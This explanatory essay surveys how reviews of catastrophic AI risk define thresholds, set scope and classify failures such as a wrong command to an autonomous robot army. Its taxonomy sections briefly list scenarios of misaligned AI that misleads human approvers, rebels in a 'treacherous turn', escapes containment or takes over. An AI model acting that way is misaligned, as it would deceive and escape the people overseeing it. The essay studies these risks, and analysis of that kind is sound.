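# How reviews of catastrophic AI risk list and rank failures such as wrong commands to robot armies

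## What these reviews are and what a wrong command to a robot army means

Reviews of catastrophic AI risk survey the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to mass death or the end of civilisation, and judge which of them deserve attention. Some of these dangers involve AI far beyond anything that exists, while others need only machines that follow orders. In one of the latter, a state has built a large force of armed robots that can choose and attack targets on their own, and the whole force takes its orders through one command system. The force attacks people nobody meant to harm because a commander gave the wrong order, the machines misread a sensible one, or a fault altered the order on the way.

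Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) list "Wrong command to robotic army" as one of several dozen entries in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the error itself in one clause: "a large autonomous army could attack humans because of a command error". They put the scenario among the dangers of narrow AI, meaning software that is good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence, so it does not depend on a machine smarter than people.

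### The vocabulary of a review

A review's list of dangers is its catalogue, and each item is an entry. An entry usually describes a failure mode, which is one distinct way in which a system, or the people using it, can go wrong and cause harm. A wrong command is a failure mode, but on its own it is far from a catastrophe, since someone may catch the mistake, and a small force can do only limited damage. The pathway is the whole chain of events from the first failure to the catastrophic outcome. In this case, someone gives the wrong command, the robots accept it, whoever should stop them fails to, and the killing spreads. A person can consistently think that armies will certainly give robots wrong commands and that the full pathway is very unlikely.

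A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale. The amount of harm required varies between reviews, so a reader has to check each one's threshold before comparing them. Turchin and Denkenberger set theirs at human extinction or the end of civilisation. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which could include a world dictatorship that never ended. If a robot army killed hundreds of millions of people but the survivors were able to rebuild, that would be a global catastrophe under a lower threshold than Turchin and Denkenberger's, but not an existential one.

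### Who writes reviews, and for what

Academics write many of these reviews. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification appeared in the journal *AI & Society*. The academic book *The Era of Global Risk* includes a chapter by Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke on military AI as a contributor to global catastrophic risk. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone in the same book, traces the history of AI existential safety, which they define as the effort to keep AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse.

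Institutes write shorter reviews for the public. In *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*, a web page for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Eisenpress (2024) sorts examples into bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI, and warns that the list is not complete and is not a selection of the most likely dangers. The list does not include an accident with a robot army, which would fit best under systemic risks because Eisenpress describes these as arising without misuse by anyone in particular. Governments compile national risk registers to decide which emergencies to plan for. The larger AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out stronger safeguards for models with particular dangerous abilities.

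A researcher might read a review to find neglected problems, a defence ministry to decide which safeguards to pay for, and an AI company to decide which uses of its models to permit. That last decision has already caused a public fight over autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), criticised the Pentagon for rejecting that limit on February 27, 2026.

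### Four events that look alike

At least four kinds of event could lead to a robot army killing people on a vast scale, and during the first hour a witness might not be able to tell which was happening.

- A command error is an order that is mistaken, misread or wrongly transmitted, with no intent to cause the harm that follows. For example, a staff officer sends an order written for an exercise to the live force. The useful remedies catch mistakes: a second person who checks the order, a cap on how much any single order can set in motion, a way to call the machines back.
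- A hijacked force obeys an intruder. A hostile group breaks into the command system, say, and issues orders that look genuine. Checks on the commander's judgement do nothing here, because the commander gave no order. The remedy is security, and it has to cover the recall signal too, since an intruder who controls the command system may control that as well.
- A misaligned AI in command pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a state puts planning software in charge of the force and asks it to end attacks on a border, and the software treats everyone living near the border as a threat to remove. Every message arrives intact and no outsider is involved. The remedy is to correct the software's goals before it gets any authority, or never to give it the authority. Human approval helps only as long as the AI cannot mislead the people who give it.
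- A deliberate order from a ruler involves no malfunction at all. The ruler turns the force on a rebellious province and the machines do exactly what the ruler wants. Engineers have nothing to repair. The remedies are political and legal, such as divided authority over the force and officers who are able to refuse.

These remedies can conflict. A force that carries out its commander's wishes more faithfully is safer against command errors but more dangerous under a murderous ruler. Giving more people the power to stop an attack helps with both problems, but if more people can also issue orders, an intruder has more accounts to steal.

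This is why it matters which event an entry refers to. Turchin and Denkenberger sort their scenarios partly by who or what causes the harm, which they say shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI. They use separate columns for human error, "human terror", AI that is not aligned with human values and AI that serves malevolent people. These columns do not exactly match the four events above, because the "human terror" column includes both hackers and states and so does not separate a hijacking from a ruler's order.

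Command errors are also hard to distinguish from misaligned AI, because a machine that misreads an order may behave the same way as one with the wrong goal. One workable test is whether the attack would still have happened if the right order had arrived and the machine had interpreted it correctly. If not, it was a command error. Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish the two by how much of an agent the AI is. They count bad programming as human error until the AI has a model of itself and final goals of its own. They also point out that real accidents usually combine failures at several levels, from missing regulation to a careless operator, though most have one main contributor, and they would focus prevention there.

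### Human control of weapons

How easily a wrong order leads to deaths depends on what people still do between the order and the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains three degrees of human control from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human "in the loop", a person selects the target or group of targets and the weapon attacks only those. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

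If an exercise order reaches the live force, the chance of stopping it depends on what role people have. If people have to approve each attack, all of them have to miss the mistake, and somebody will probably ask why the targets make no sense. If people only supervise, one of them has to notice in time and the means of halting the machines has to work. If they do neither, only the limits the designers built in remain. So the scenario assumes either full autonomy or supervision that has failed.

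US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some news reports have claimed it does. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level for every situation. A person can satisfy the rule by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling the attack. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review for "urgent military need".

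The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and otherwise to break off or get more input from the operator. This protects against a machine that strays. The protection seems weaker against a mistaken order, because the machine receives the commander's intentions only through that order.

These rules were under revision during 2026. On June 5 President Trump directed the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. A Senate committee moved partly in the other direction. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons but would also legally require human supervision, a means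 of stopping each system, and a fail-safe for returning it to manual control. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help researchers estimate the odds of a command error. Liang thought it uncertain whether the bill would pass Congress.

Other countries word the requirement differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, including the American one. States have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, although a group of government experts has spent years on the subject. The group adopted its latest report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means even within the American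 debate.

### Autonomous forces in late 2026

Loose definitions make it hard to say how many autonomous weapons are in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August campaign briefing calling for a treaty, describes them as already on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. In March, the Congressional Research Service wrote that lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development". Both statements can be true if only a few such weapons are in use, or if the campaigners count weapons that the Pentagon would class as supervised.

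The United States has used AI in the war with Iran that began in late February 2026. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* described the conflict as a first look at how the US military uses AI tools and some of its new autonomous weapons. Much of the AI is used before any weapon is fired. ABC17 News reported on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that identifies possible targets and puts them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the entire department was using it. Because people decide what to do with Maven's output, a person would still have to approve a wrong target before the military acted on it.

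Single drones can go further. In September 2026, Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and successfully bombed it, using a map drawn by a person. The map was part of the human instruction, so a mistake in it would have been a command error, though only one drone would have carried it out.

Control of many machines at once is newer. Ukrainian troops have begun to direct whole groups of drones together, according to the Ukrainian outlet Texty in *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once", November 2026). They use the technology to carry supplies to the front, and in a month it doubled the cargo they delivered. The Pentagon wants broader software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that would let one operator assign tasks to a fleet of unmanned vehicles of different makes, across more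 than one domain of warfare. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the department's announcement of November 19, describes a programme still in development, with the results of its industry competition yet to come.

The United States is also building a headquarters for such forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and as a way to link drone purchasing with use in the field. The command is still mostly a plan. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a deadline of January 7, 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander, and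 a date of October 1, 2027 for a first working capability. A new command of this type also needs authorisation from Congress.

None of this is close to the army in the scenario, which needs very large numbers of armed machines, permission for them to attack without anyone's approval, and a single channel through which one order reaches them all. No American, Ukrainian or Swedish system described above has been shown to combine the three. The Ukrainian groups carry cargo, the Swedish drone acted alone, and Maven's results go to people. Even a finished Autonomous Warfare Command would not necessarily supply the missing channel, because a shared headquarters can buy drones and train crews while many separate units still give the orders. A full estimate would also have to include the Chinese and Russian military drone programmes. On the American side, the Orchestrator is the most relevant project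 because it is meant to increase the number and variety of machines that one person's order can reach.

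## Deciding what counts as catastrophic and which AI systems to cover

Before listing any failures, reviewers decide how much harm an event must do to count as catastrophic and which AI systems to examine. Either decision can exclude a wrong order to a robot army, a kind of force that does not yet exist, however likely that accident is. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a "divisive and often confusing debate" about how to define and prioritise severe AI hazards, and warns that the confusion could hinder policymakers.

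### Thresholds for a catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger's threshold, extinction or the end of civilisation, is very strict. In a separate paper, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017), they cite a lower threshold, which the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, set in 2016 at a billion deaths or around a tenth of humanity. With more than 8 billion people alive, a tenth is now a little over 800 million, so an accident that killed 900 million would meet only the second criterion.

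Other thresholds are lower still. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, uses several measures, including a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, which it quotes from a paper submitted to the United Nations disaster-reduction office. When MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed experts for its 2026 study, it defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

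Suppose a mistaken order sends a robot force into one city, where it kills 50,000 people. In a second version, the force kills 5 million people across a region. In a third, 2 billion people die across several continents.

| Deaths | Extinction or end of civilisation | A billion deaths or a tenth of humanity | Over 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Over a million deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
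| 50,000 | No | No | Only if damage exceeds $10 trillion | Only if losses reach $100 billion |
| 5 million | No | No | Only if damage exceeds $10 trillion | Yes |
| 2 billion | Depends on whether civilisation survives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On deaths alone, the attack on one city is not a catastrophe by any of these standards. MIT FutureTech would call it "severe", the level below catastrophic, which covers up to a million deaths. But the group told its experts to rate an event by its worst type of harm, so the attack would count as catastrophic if it also destroyed $100 billion of property. That could happen in a large, rich city but might not in a poor one with just as many dead. The scale also has no level for an attack that does $40 billion of property damage, because severe damage stops at $10 billion and catastrophic damage starts at $100 billion.

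The reviews differ most over the version with 5 million deaths. It would be far deadlier than any industrial accident on record, but it clearly counts as catastrophic only under the lowest threshold. A reviewer who uses the billion-death standard could leave it out without inconsistency.

If the accident killed 2 billion people, about 6 billion would still be alive, and the difficulty would be deciding whether civilisation had collapsed. In their paper on communication, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a true collapse as a drastic fall in population and a breakdown of connections between the survivors. They also cite a definition based on the loss of long-distance trade, widespread conflict and the loss of government, and they acknowledge that there is little agreement. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the accident belongs in a catalogue with the strictest threshold.

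Reviewers also have to decide which deaths to count. If the 50,000 victims live in a nuclear-armed state and its leaders retaliate, the accident could lead to a nuclear war, which Willis and colleagues write could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. If reviewers count those later deaths, the smallest of the three accidents might pass every threshold. But those deaths would probably also appear under nuclear war in the same review, and a reviewer who adds up the entries would count them twice.

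### Choosing between a high and a low threshold

An advantage of a low threshold is that there are historical examples. Willis and colleagues point out that global catastrophes by the 10-million standard have already happened, including the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars and famines. But ordinary causes of death also meet the standard. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Willis and colleagues conclude that the standard must be meant for new events with a sudden onset, and they object that this leaves out slow processes such as climate change. It would not leave out an attack caused by a command error, which would be both new and sudden.

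The argument for a high threshold is that extinction also prevents all future generations from existing, which makes it much worse than even a very large disaster with survivors. Someone who accepts this may still want to list smaller disasters, because they can lead to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger propose assigning any global catastrophe at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and they give a 10% chance that a collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe.

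Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century that a wrong command to a robot army kills a billion people. With the 1% floor, the chance of extinction by that route is at least 1 in 100,000. But the 1% is the authors' judgement, and the same passage quotes a much lower figure from the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. If a robot-army disaster led to extinction that rarely, the reviewer's result would be 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Oman was estimating the effect of one scenario, not everything that might happen afterwards in a weakened world, which could explain part of the gap. The gap still seems too large to treat the 1% as settled.

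Authors do not always use their own thresholds to exclude scenarios. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification table lists swarms of small killer drones beside a wrong command to a robot army, although their text calls the drone scenario unlikely to pose a global catastrophic risk. They wanted a full range of hypotheses first and left the relative probabilities to future work. They included the command error because they thought it worth considering, not because they had shown that a robot army could end civilisation.

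### Which AI systems a review covers

The period a review considers partly determines which AI systems it covers. Turchin and Denkenberger cover systems from the software of 2018 to an AI that spreads through the galaxy, and they list a wrong command to a robot army under "robotic brains", which they thought could appear as early as 2024. MIT FutureTech asked about harm between 2025 and 2030. If the first robot army appears in 2035, an accident with it would fall outside that period, even if it killed enough people to pass the group's threshold many times over. RAND's assessment covers the following 30 years, so it could include such an accident.

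When reviews leave out robot armies, the more common reason is their military purpose. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), part of a series that governments set up after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, excluded military applications such as lethal autonomous weapons because other forums cover them.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), focuses more narrowly on "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Its eight risk topics are criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy. Military use is not among them. Bengio says the focus is narrower because emerging risks are highly uncertain, which makes rigorous analysis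 of them especially valuable, and because the report is meant to complement other assessments.

A robot army could fall outside this scope because its machines might run on narrow targeting software and because its purpose is military. The first reason may stop applying, since Bengio and colleagues already count several robotics models as general-purpose AI, and an army could one day use similar models to interpret orders. Some of their analysis would then apply directly. They write that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, pose heightened risks because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. An armed robot force acting on a misread order would pose the same problem.

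The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar exclusion more openly. The writing group, most of whom work at institutions in Beijing, calls military AI an important part of safety governance but places it outside the report's research focus. The report does cover "embodied" AI, such as robots and vehicles, in civilian settings. For dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the group recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keep options for human takeover, reduced functionality and shutdown. The same precautions would be useful for robot armies, although the advice is not addressed to the people planning them.

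### European law and the companies' own frameworks

European law makes the exclusion of military AI binding. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A company that offers a general-purpose model to the public therefore keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among its customers. But if the army builds the model into its own command system, the Act does not cover that system.

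The Act also imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Bengio and colleagues warn that the term has two meanings. They use it for risks that come from widespread use of AI across society, while in the Act it refers to models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, names four such risks for signatories to assess:

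- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. But even without the military exclusion, those four would be a poor fit for a command error. Loss of control might cover a robot force that ignored its recall signal, but none of the four would cover a force that carried out a mistaken order perfectly.

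Developers' own frameworks resemble the Code. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Outside researchers name similar harms. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control as its examples of catastrophic harm.

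Such frameworks omit command errors partly because they set thresholds for what a model can do, while the danger from a wrong order depends mostly on where someone installs the model and how much they connect to it. A model could fall below every threshold and still misread an order that goes to 100,000 armed machines. Companies can control this danger more directly through conditions on use than through such thresholds, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon.

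### Two reviews that cover military AI

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers AI only in military decision-making. Its other four risks are climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, and asteroids.

In her chapter, the political scientist Denise Garcia (2026) is mainly concerned with decision support systems, software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. She argues that such a system could cause accidental escalation if it fails, meets a situation it cannot handle, or is hacked. The software's speed increases this risk, because commanders may act on a recommendation when they would once have waited for a detailed analysis. She considers AI most dangerous in the command and control of nuclear weapons, where it could produce more false alarms and make leaders doubt that their own forces would survive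 a first strike.

Garcia's main scenario resembles the command error, but in it a person acts on a machine's bad advice, whereas in the robot-army scenario the machines receive a bad order from a person. One can lead to the other, since a commander who trusts a false warning may send the army a mistaken order. But they need different safeguards. Better scrutiny of the software's advice would stop that order, but it would not prevent a fault from altering a sound order on its way to the robots.

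Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 to give policymakers and emergency planners a comprehensive assessment of dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The Act makes the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for coordinating the assessment. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to the government's emergency plans and test that strategy in a national exercise. RAND, which runs a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security, did the assessment. In 2025 it published a separate study of extinction alone.

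Willis and colleagues cover six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The law defines global catastrophic risk by events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without giving a number of deaths. The accident with 2 billion deaths would surely qualify, and the one with 5 million might if it also caused governments or supply chains to break down in much of the world.

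Willis and colleagues argue that AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid hits the ground and a pandemic makes people ill, but AI makes other dangers more likely or more severe. It can do this by helping malicious people or by influencing critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals. Two of the technical weaknesses they describe could cause a robot force to misread an order. In a specification failure, the rule given to a system does not fully capture what people want from it. In a robustness failure, the system malfunctions because it receives an input unlike those it was trained on.

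It is less clear how to classify the resulting deaths. The six hazards include nuclear war but not conventional war, so if the robots killed people without starting a nuclear war, AI would not be amplifying any listed hazard. The closest fit is probably RAND's broader category of AI that disrupts social, governance and economic systems. The idea that AI has no physical effect is also harder to defend for a robot army than for a chatbot. The robots would not have attacked without the software, although one can reasonably say that the guns do the killing and the software only directs them.

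Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk and little rigorous modelling. They judged the evidence inadequate to suggest that AI's effects on other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years. They suggest ways to respond to and recover from the other hazards, but mark this as not applicable for AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. "AI catastrophe" is too vague to plan for. A specific entry, such as wrong commands to robot armies, might help because planners could at least ask who would detect a wrong order, who could halt the machines and how civilians would be warned.

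### Whether military AI should be left out

The simplest defence of a narrow scope is legal. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and its legislators considered international law better suited to governing the use of AI in lethal force. An AI company also has no authority over an army's chain of command, even when the army uses its model.

Another reason is the lack of evidence. States keep their military AI secret, which, as Garcia writes, makes it impossible for others to assess their intentions. Willis and colleagues used only unclassified literature. A reviewer rating the risk of a robot-army accident may have little to use beyond published policy and guesswork, and a guess listed beside a well-documented danger can seem better supported than it is.

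A narrow review can also give advice that its readers are able to follow. A developer can test whether a model helps with bioweapons before releasing it. But a defence ministry decides how many robots one order can reach, and it is unlikely to look for guidance in a company's safety framework.

These are good reasons for any single document, but the choice becomes a problem when nearly all of them make it. Turchin and Denkenberger call a risk "orphaned" if it was mentioned in the literature but has dropped out of current scientific discussion, and they blame fashion and conflicts between groups of researchers. Scope rules can also orphan a risk, even if no one has judged it unimportant.

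The usual reply is correct that other forums deal with military AI. In its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes more than a decade of intergovernmental discussion of autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly and Security Council have also taken up military AI more broadly, and it has its own series of summits. But Garcia finds these efforts fragmented, with some applications under several frameworks and others under none. She picks out two unresolved questions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons: what counts as meaningful human control, and how the laws of war apply to decision support systems. Answering both would make a command error less likely, but neither is about how many people one faulty order could kill, which is the question for a review of catastrophic risk.

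The argument from evidence is also partly circular, because people seldom collect evidence on a danger that no one has listed. Even in civilian AI, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Military near misses are presumably even harder to learn about.

The case for exclusion therefore seems strong for a law or a company framework, which has to stay within its authors' powers. It is weaker for a general survey of catastrophic AI risk, because readers may assume that a risk left out is small. Such a survey could list the command error as "not assessed" and name the body that should assess it. This would take one line and would not require the reviewers to invent a probability.

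## Collecting failure modes and sorting them

After settling the scope, reviewers gather as many failure modes as they can and sort them into groups. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification lists a wrong command to a robot army as a separate entry. Three other well-known schemes do not, so readers have to work out which of the broader categories covers the accident.

### From a diagram to a grid

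Turchin and Denkenberger collected their scenarios mostly from earlier writing. Turchin presented an early version of the classification as a diagram at a Moscow meetup in June 2015 and posted it online as *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle any kind of intellectual task.) He took most of the ideas from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and two blogs, and added some new ones. The 2018 paper draws on several more lists, including a joke table of the ways a friendly AI might fail. It cites no source for the command error, which may be Turchin and Denkenberger's own idea.

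They sort the scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency (roughly, the ability to act on one's own goals) leads to the disaster. The rows run from less to more powerful AI. Because they expect AI to grow steadily more powerful, scenarios in lower rows also leave more time to prepare a defence.

| Row | What the AI is like | Filled cells out of 10 | One of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
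| Narrow AI | Existing software, for example for driving cars or playing games | 5 | Accident in critical infrastructure |
| Robotic brains | Machines with some grasp of language, such as military drones and home robots | 7 | Wrong command to robotic army |
| Human-level AI | About as capable as a person | 2 | Robots replace humans |
| Treacherous turn | Rebelling against its creators | 2 | AI kills humans for world domination |
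| Jailed AI | Has rebelled, but its creators still contain it | 1 | AI creates a catastrophe in order to escape |
| Hidden AI | Has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over | 1 | AI uses human atoms as material |
| Singleton AI | Rules the Earth | 6 | An AI that turns everything into paperclips |
| Galactic AI | Spreads far beyond the Earth | 2 | Alien AI attack |

Three of the ten columns are about people: those who make errors, those who commit "human terror", and those who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as the owners of an AI company who put profit before safety. Another column covers the AI's own errors and bugs. Three more cover a bad relationship between people and an AI with goals, which may not share human values, may misunderstand them, or may faithfully serve malevolent people. The remaining three cover several agents whose actions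 combine badly, as in an arms race; AI without goals that only answers questions or serves as a tool; and disasters that happen because no AI was there to prevent them.

That makes 80 cells, of which 26 have an entry. The authors call the entries "iconic examples", so a cell usually holds one representative scenario. The text also describes other scenarios that have no cell.

### The command error and its neighbours

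The wrong command to a robot army is in the second row, where "robotic brains" meets "human error". This row is the fullest in the grid. The cells to the right of the command error contain swarms of small killer drones, the early adoption of untested AI, ransomware that improves itself, an economy that no longer needs humans, a super-addictive drug, and other catastrophic risks that nobody controls because there is no AI capable of controlling them. The cell above the command error contains an accident in critical infrastructure, and the six cells below it are empty.

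Apart from the one clause about an army attacking humans because of a command error, the text has only a four-sentence passage on the subject, titled "Slaughterbots and the dangers of a robotic army". According to the passage, a machine can have goals and a model of the world without having general intelligence. A self-driving car, for example, has the goal of reaching its destination, sets itself smaller goals as it plans a route, and predicts the consequences of its own actions. The passage's conclusion is that people could turn machines with this limited intelligence and agency into dangerous weapons that choose their own targets.

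They do little more than name the scenario. They do not discuss who would give such an army its orders, how an order could go wrong, how many machines would obey it or why nobody could stop them. A reader can infer a few details from the row's description. Robotic brains have some natural language, so a commander could presumably give them orders in words, which they could misread.

The authors write much more about hijacked machines than about wrong commands. They suggest that a computer virus with some AI in it might cause human extinction if it affected billions of sophisticated and fairly autonomous robots. That argument does not apply to a wrong command, because an order reaches only the machines that accept orders from the sender, while a virus can spread between armies, companies and homes. They also consider almost the opposite of a wrong command, in which an AI that runs the world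 stops working and military drones, continuing without central supervision, might start wars.

### What the grid is for

Turchin wrote in *AGI safety solutions map*, a companion post about ways to make AI safe, that such charts are useful because any systematic arrangement creates "free cells" that readers can try to fill. This should work for dangers too. Someone looking at the cell for human error with robotic brains could easily think of giving a robot army the wrong order. The 2018 paper does not say whether the entry came about this way.

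Turchin and Denkenberger say that the classification helped them identify several risks that people typically overlook. They highlight bioterrorists using narrow AI, a "young" AI that is only slightly more capable than humans and has to fight for its survival, and an advanced AI that halts. The command error is not one of these risks. It could be one of the "orphaned" risks they wanted to bring back into discussion, but they do not mark which entries those are.

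Before listing the dangers of narrow AI, they also explain that they left out some items that might give terrorists ideas, and they call the list "intentionally incomplete". Military AI is in this part of the paper, so a reader cannot tell whether they gave the command error one clause out of caution or because they had nothing more to say.

Apart from those omissions, they think some of the most serious risks are probably missing, and they take the large number of entries as a sign that more will be found. They did not estimate relative probabilities, so a defence ministry cannot use the paper to decide whether to worry more about a wrong command or about the super-addictive drug in the same row.

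### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published a simpler scheme three years earlier, in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). It classifies dangerous AIs by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. The cause is someone's deliberate act, a mistake, something in the AI's surroundings, or a change that the AI made to itself. Two times and four causes give eight pathways. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the scheme's aim as covering every path to a dangerous system, including unlikely paths and those that might do little damage.

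Most command errors belong under mistakes after deployment, which Yampolskiy covers in more detail than Turchin and Denkenberger do. A system may hear "wreck a nice beach" when the user says "recognize speech", or handle conflicting orders badly. The user may also issue a "poorly thought-through command" that looks obviously disastrous afterwards. A hardware fault that changes a sound order on its way to the robots fits most closely under surroundings after deployment, where Yampolskiy discusses cosmic rays and manufacturing defects that flip single bits.

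This division is useful because a second officer who reads every order might catch a foolish one but would never see a flipped bit. However, the scheme doesn't show how much the machine can do, so a home robot that mishears a request for coffee is on the same pathway as a robot army that mishears an order to hold its fire.

Yampolskiy discusses robot soldiers under a different pathway, AI that people make dangerous on purpose before deployment. He considers deliberately harmful AI the most important problem in AI safety, and he points out that militaries could at any time remove the human who approves each killing. A wrong command to a robot army therefore combines a machine from one pathway with a mistake from another. Yampolskiy accepts that most problems fit several categories, and he put each where he thought it most likely to occur.

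A later version of the scheme separates more of these features. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) rate each failure on its consequences, how far people intended it, how preventable it was, and the stage of the product's life when it arose. They call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have foreseen it but nobody did. By that definition, a wrong command to a robot army could hardly count as accidental now, because the possibility has been described in print since 2018.

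Separating consequences from causes is an improvement, but the scale for consequences is of little use in a review of catastrophes. One code covers all physical harm to individuals, from inconvenience to death, whether it affects one person or the whole human race.

### Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote for the general public. They work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and they sort the dangers by their source:

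- malicious use, where people set out to cause harm
- an AI race, where competition pushes states or companies into using unsafe AI
- organisational risks, where accidents arise from complex systems and the organisations that run them
- rogue AIs, which people cannot control

They describe these sources as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. Yampolskiy's list of causes is almost the same, but he also divides them by time.

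A wrong command looks like an organisational risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives examples of that category, including the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to argue that capable organisations have terrible accidents even without much pressure from rivals. It recommends a strong safety culture, audits and several layers of defence. An army would probably want the same measures to avoid sending exercise orders to its live force.

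The paper's closest scenario to a robot-army accident is "Automated Warfare", a short story in the chapter on the AI race. Military officials find that AI systems reliably make better decisions than people. A new technology then makes surprise attacks faster and harder to detect. Fearing that they could not respond in time, the officials reluctantly let AI systems retaliate without human approval. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that every country automate less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back at once. The other side's systems retaliate automatically, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

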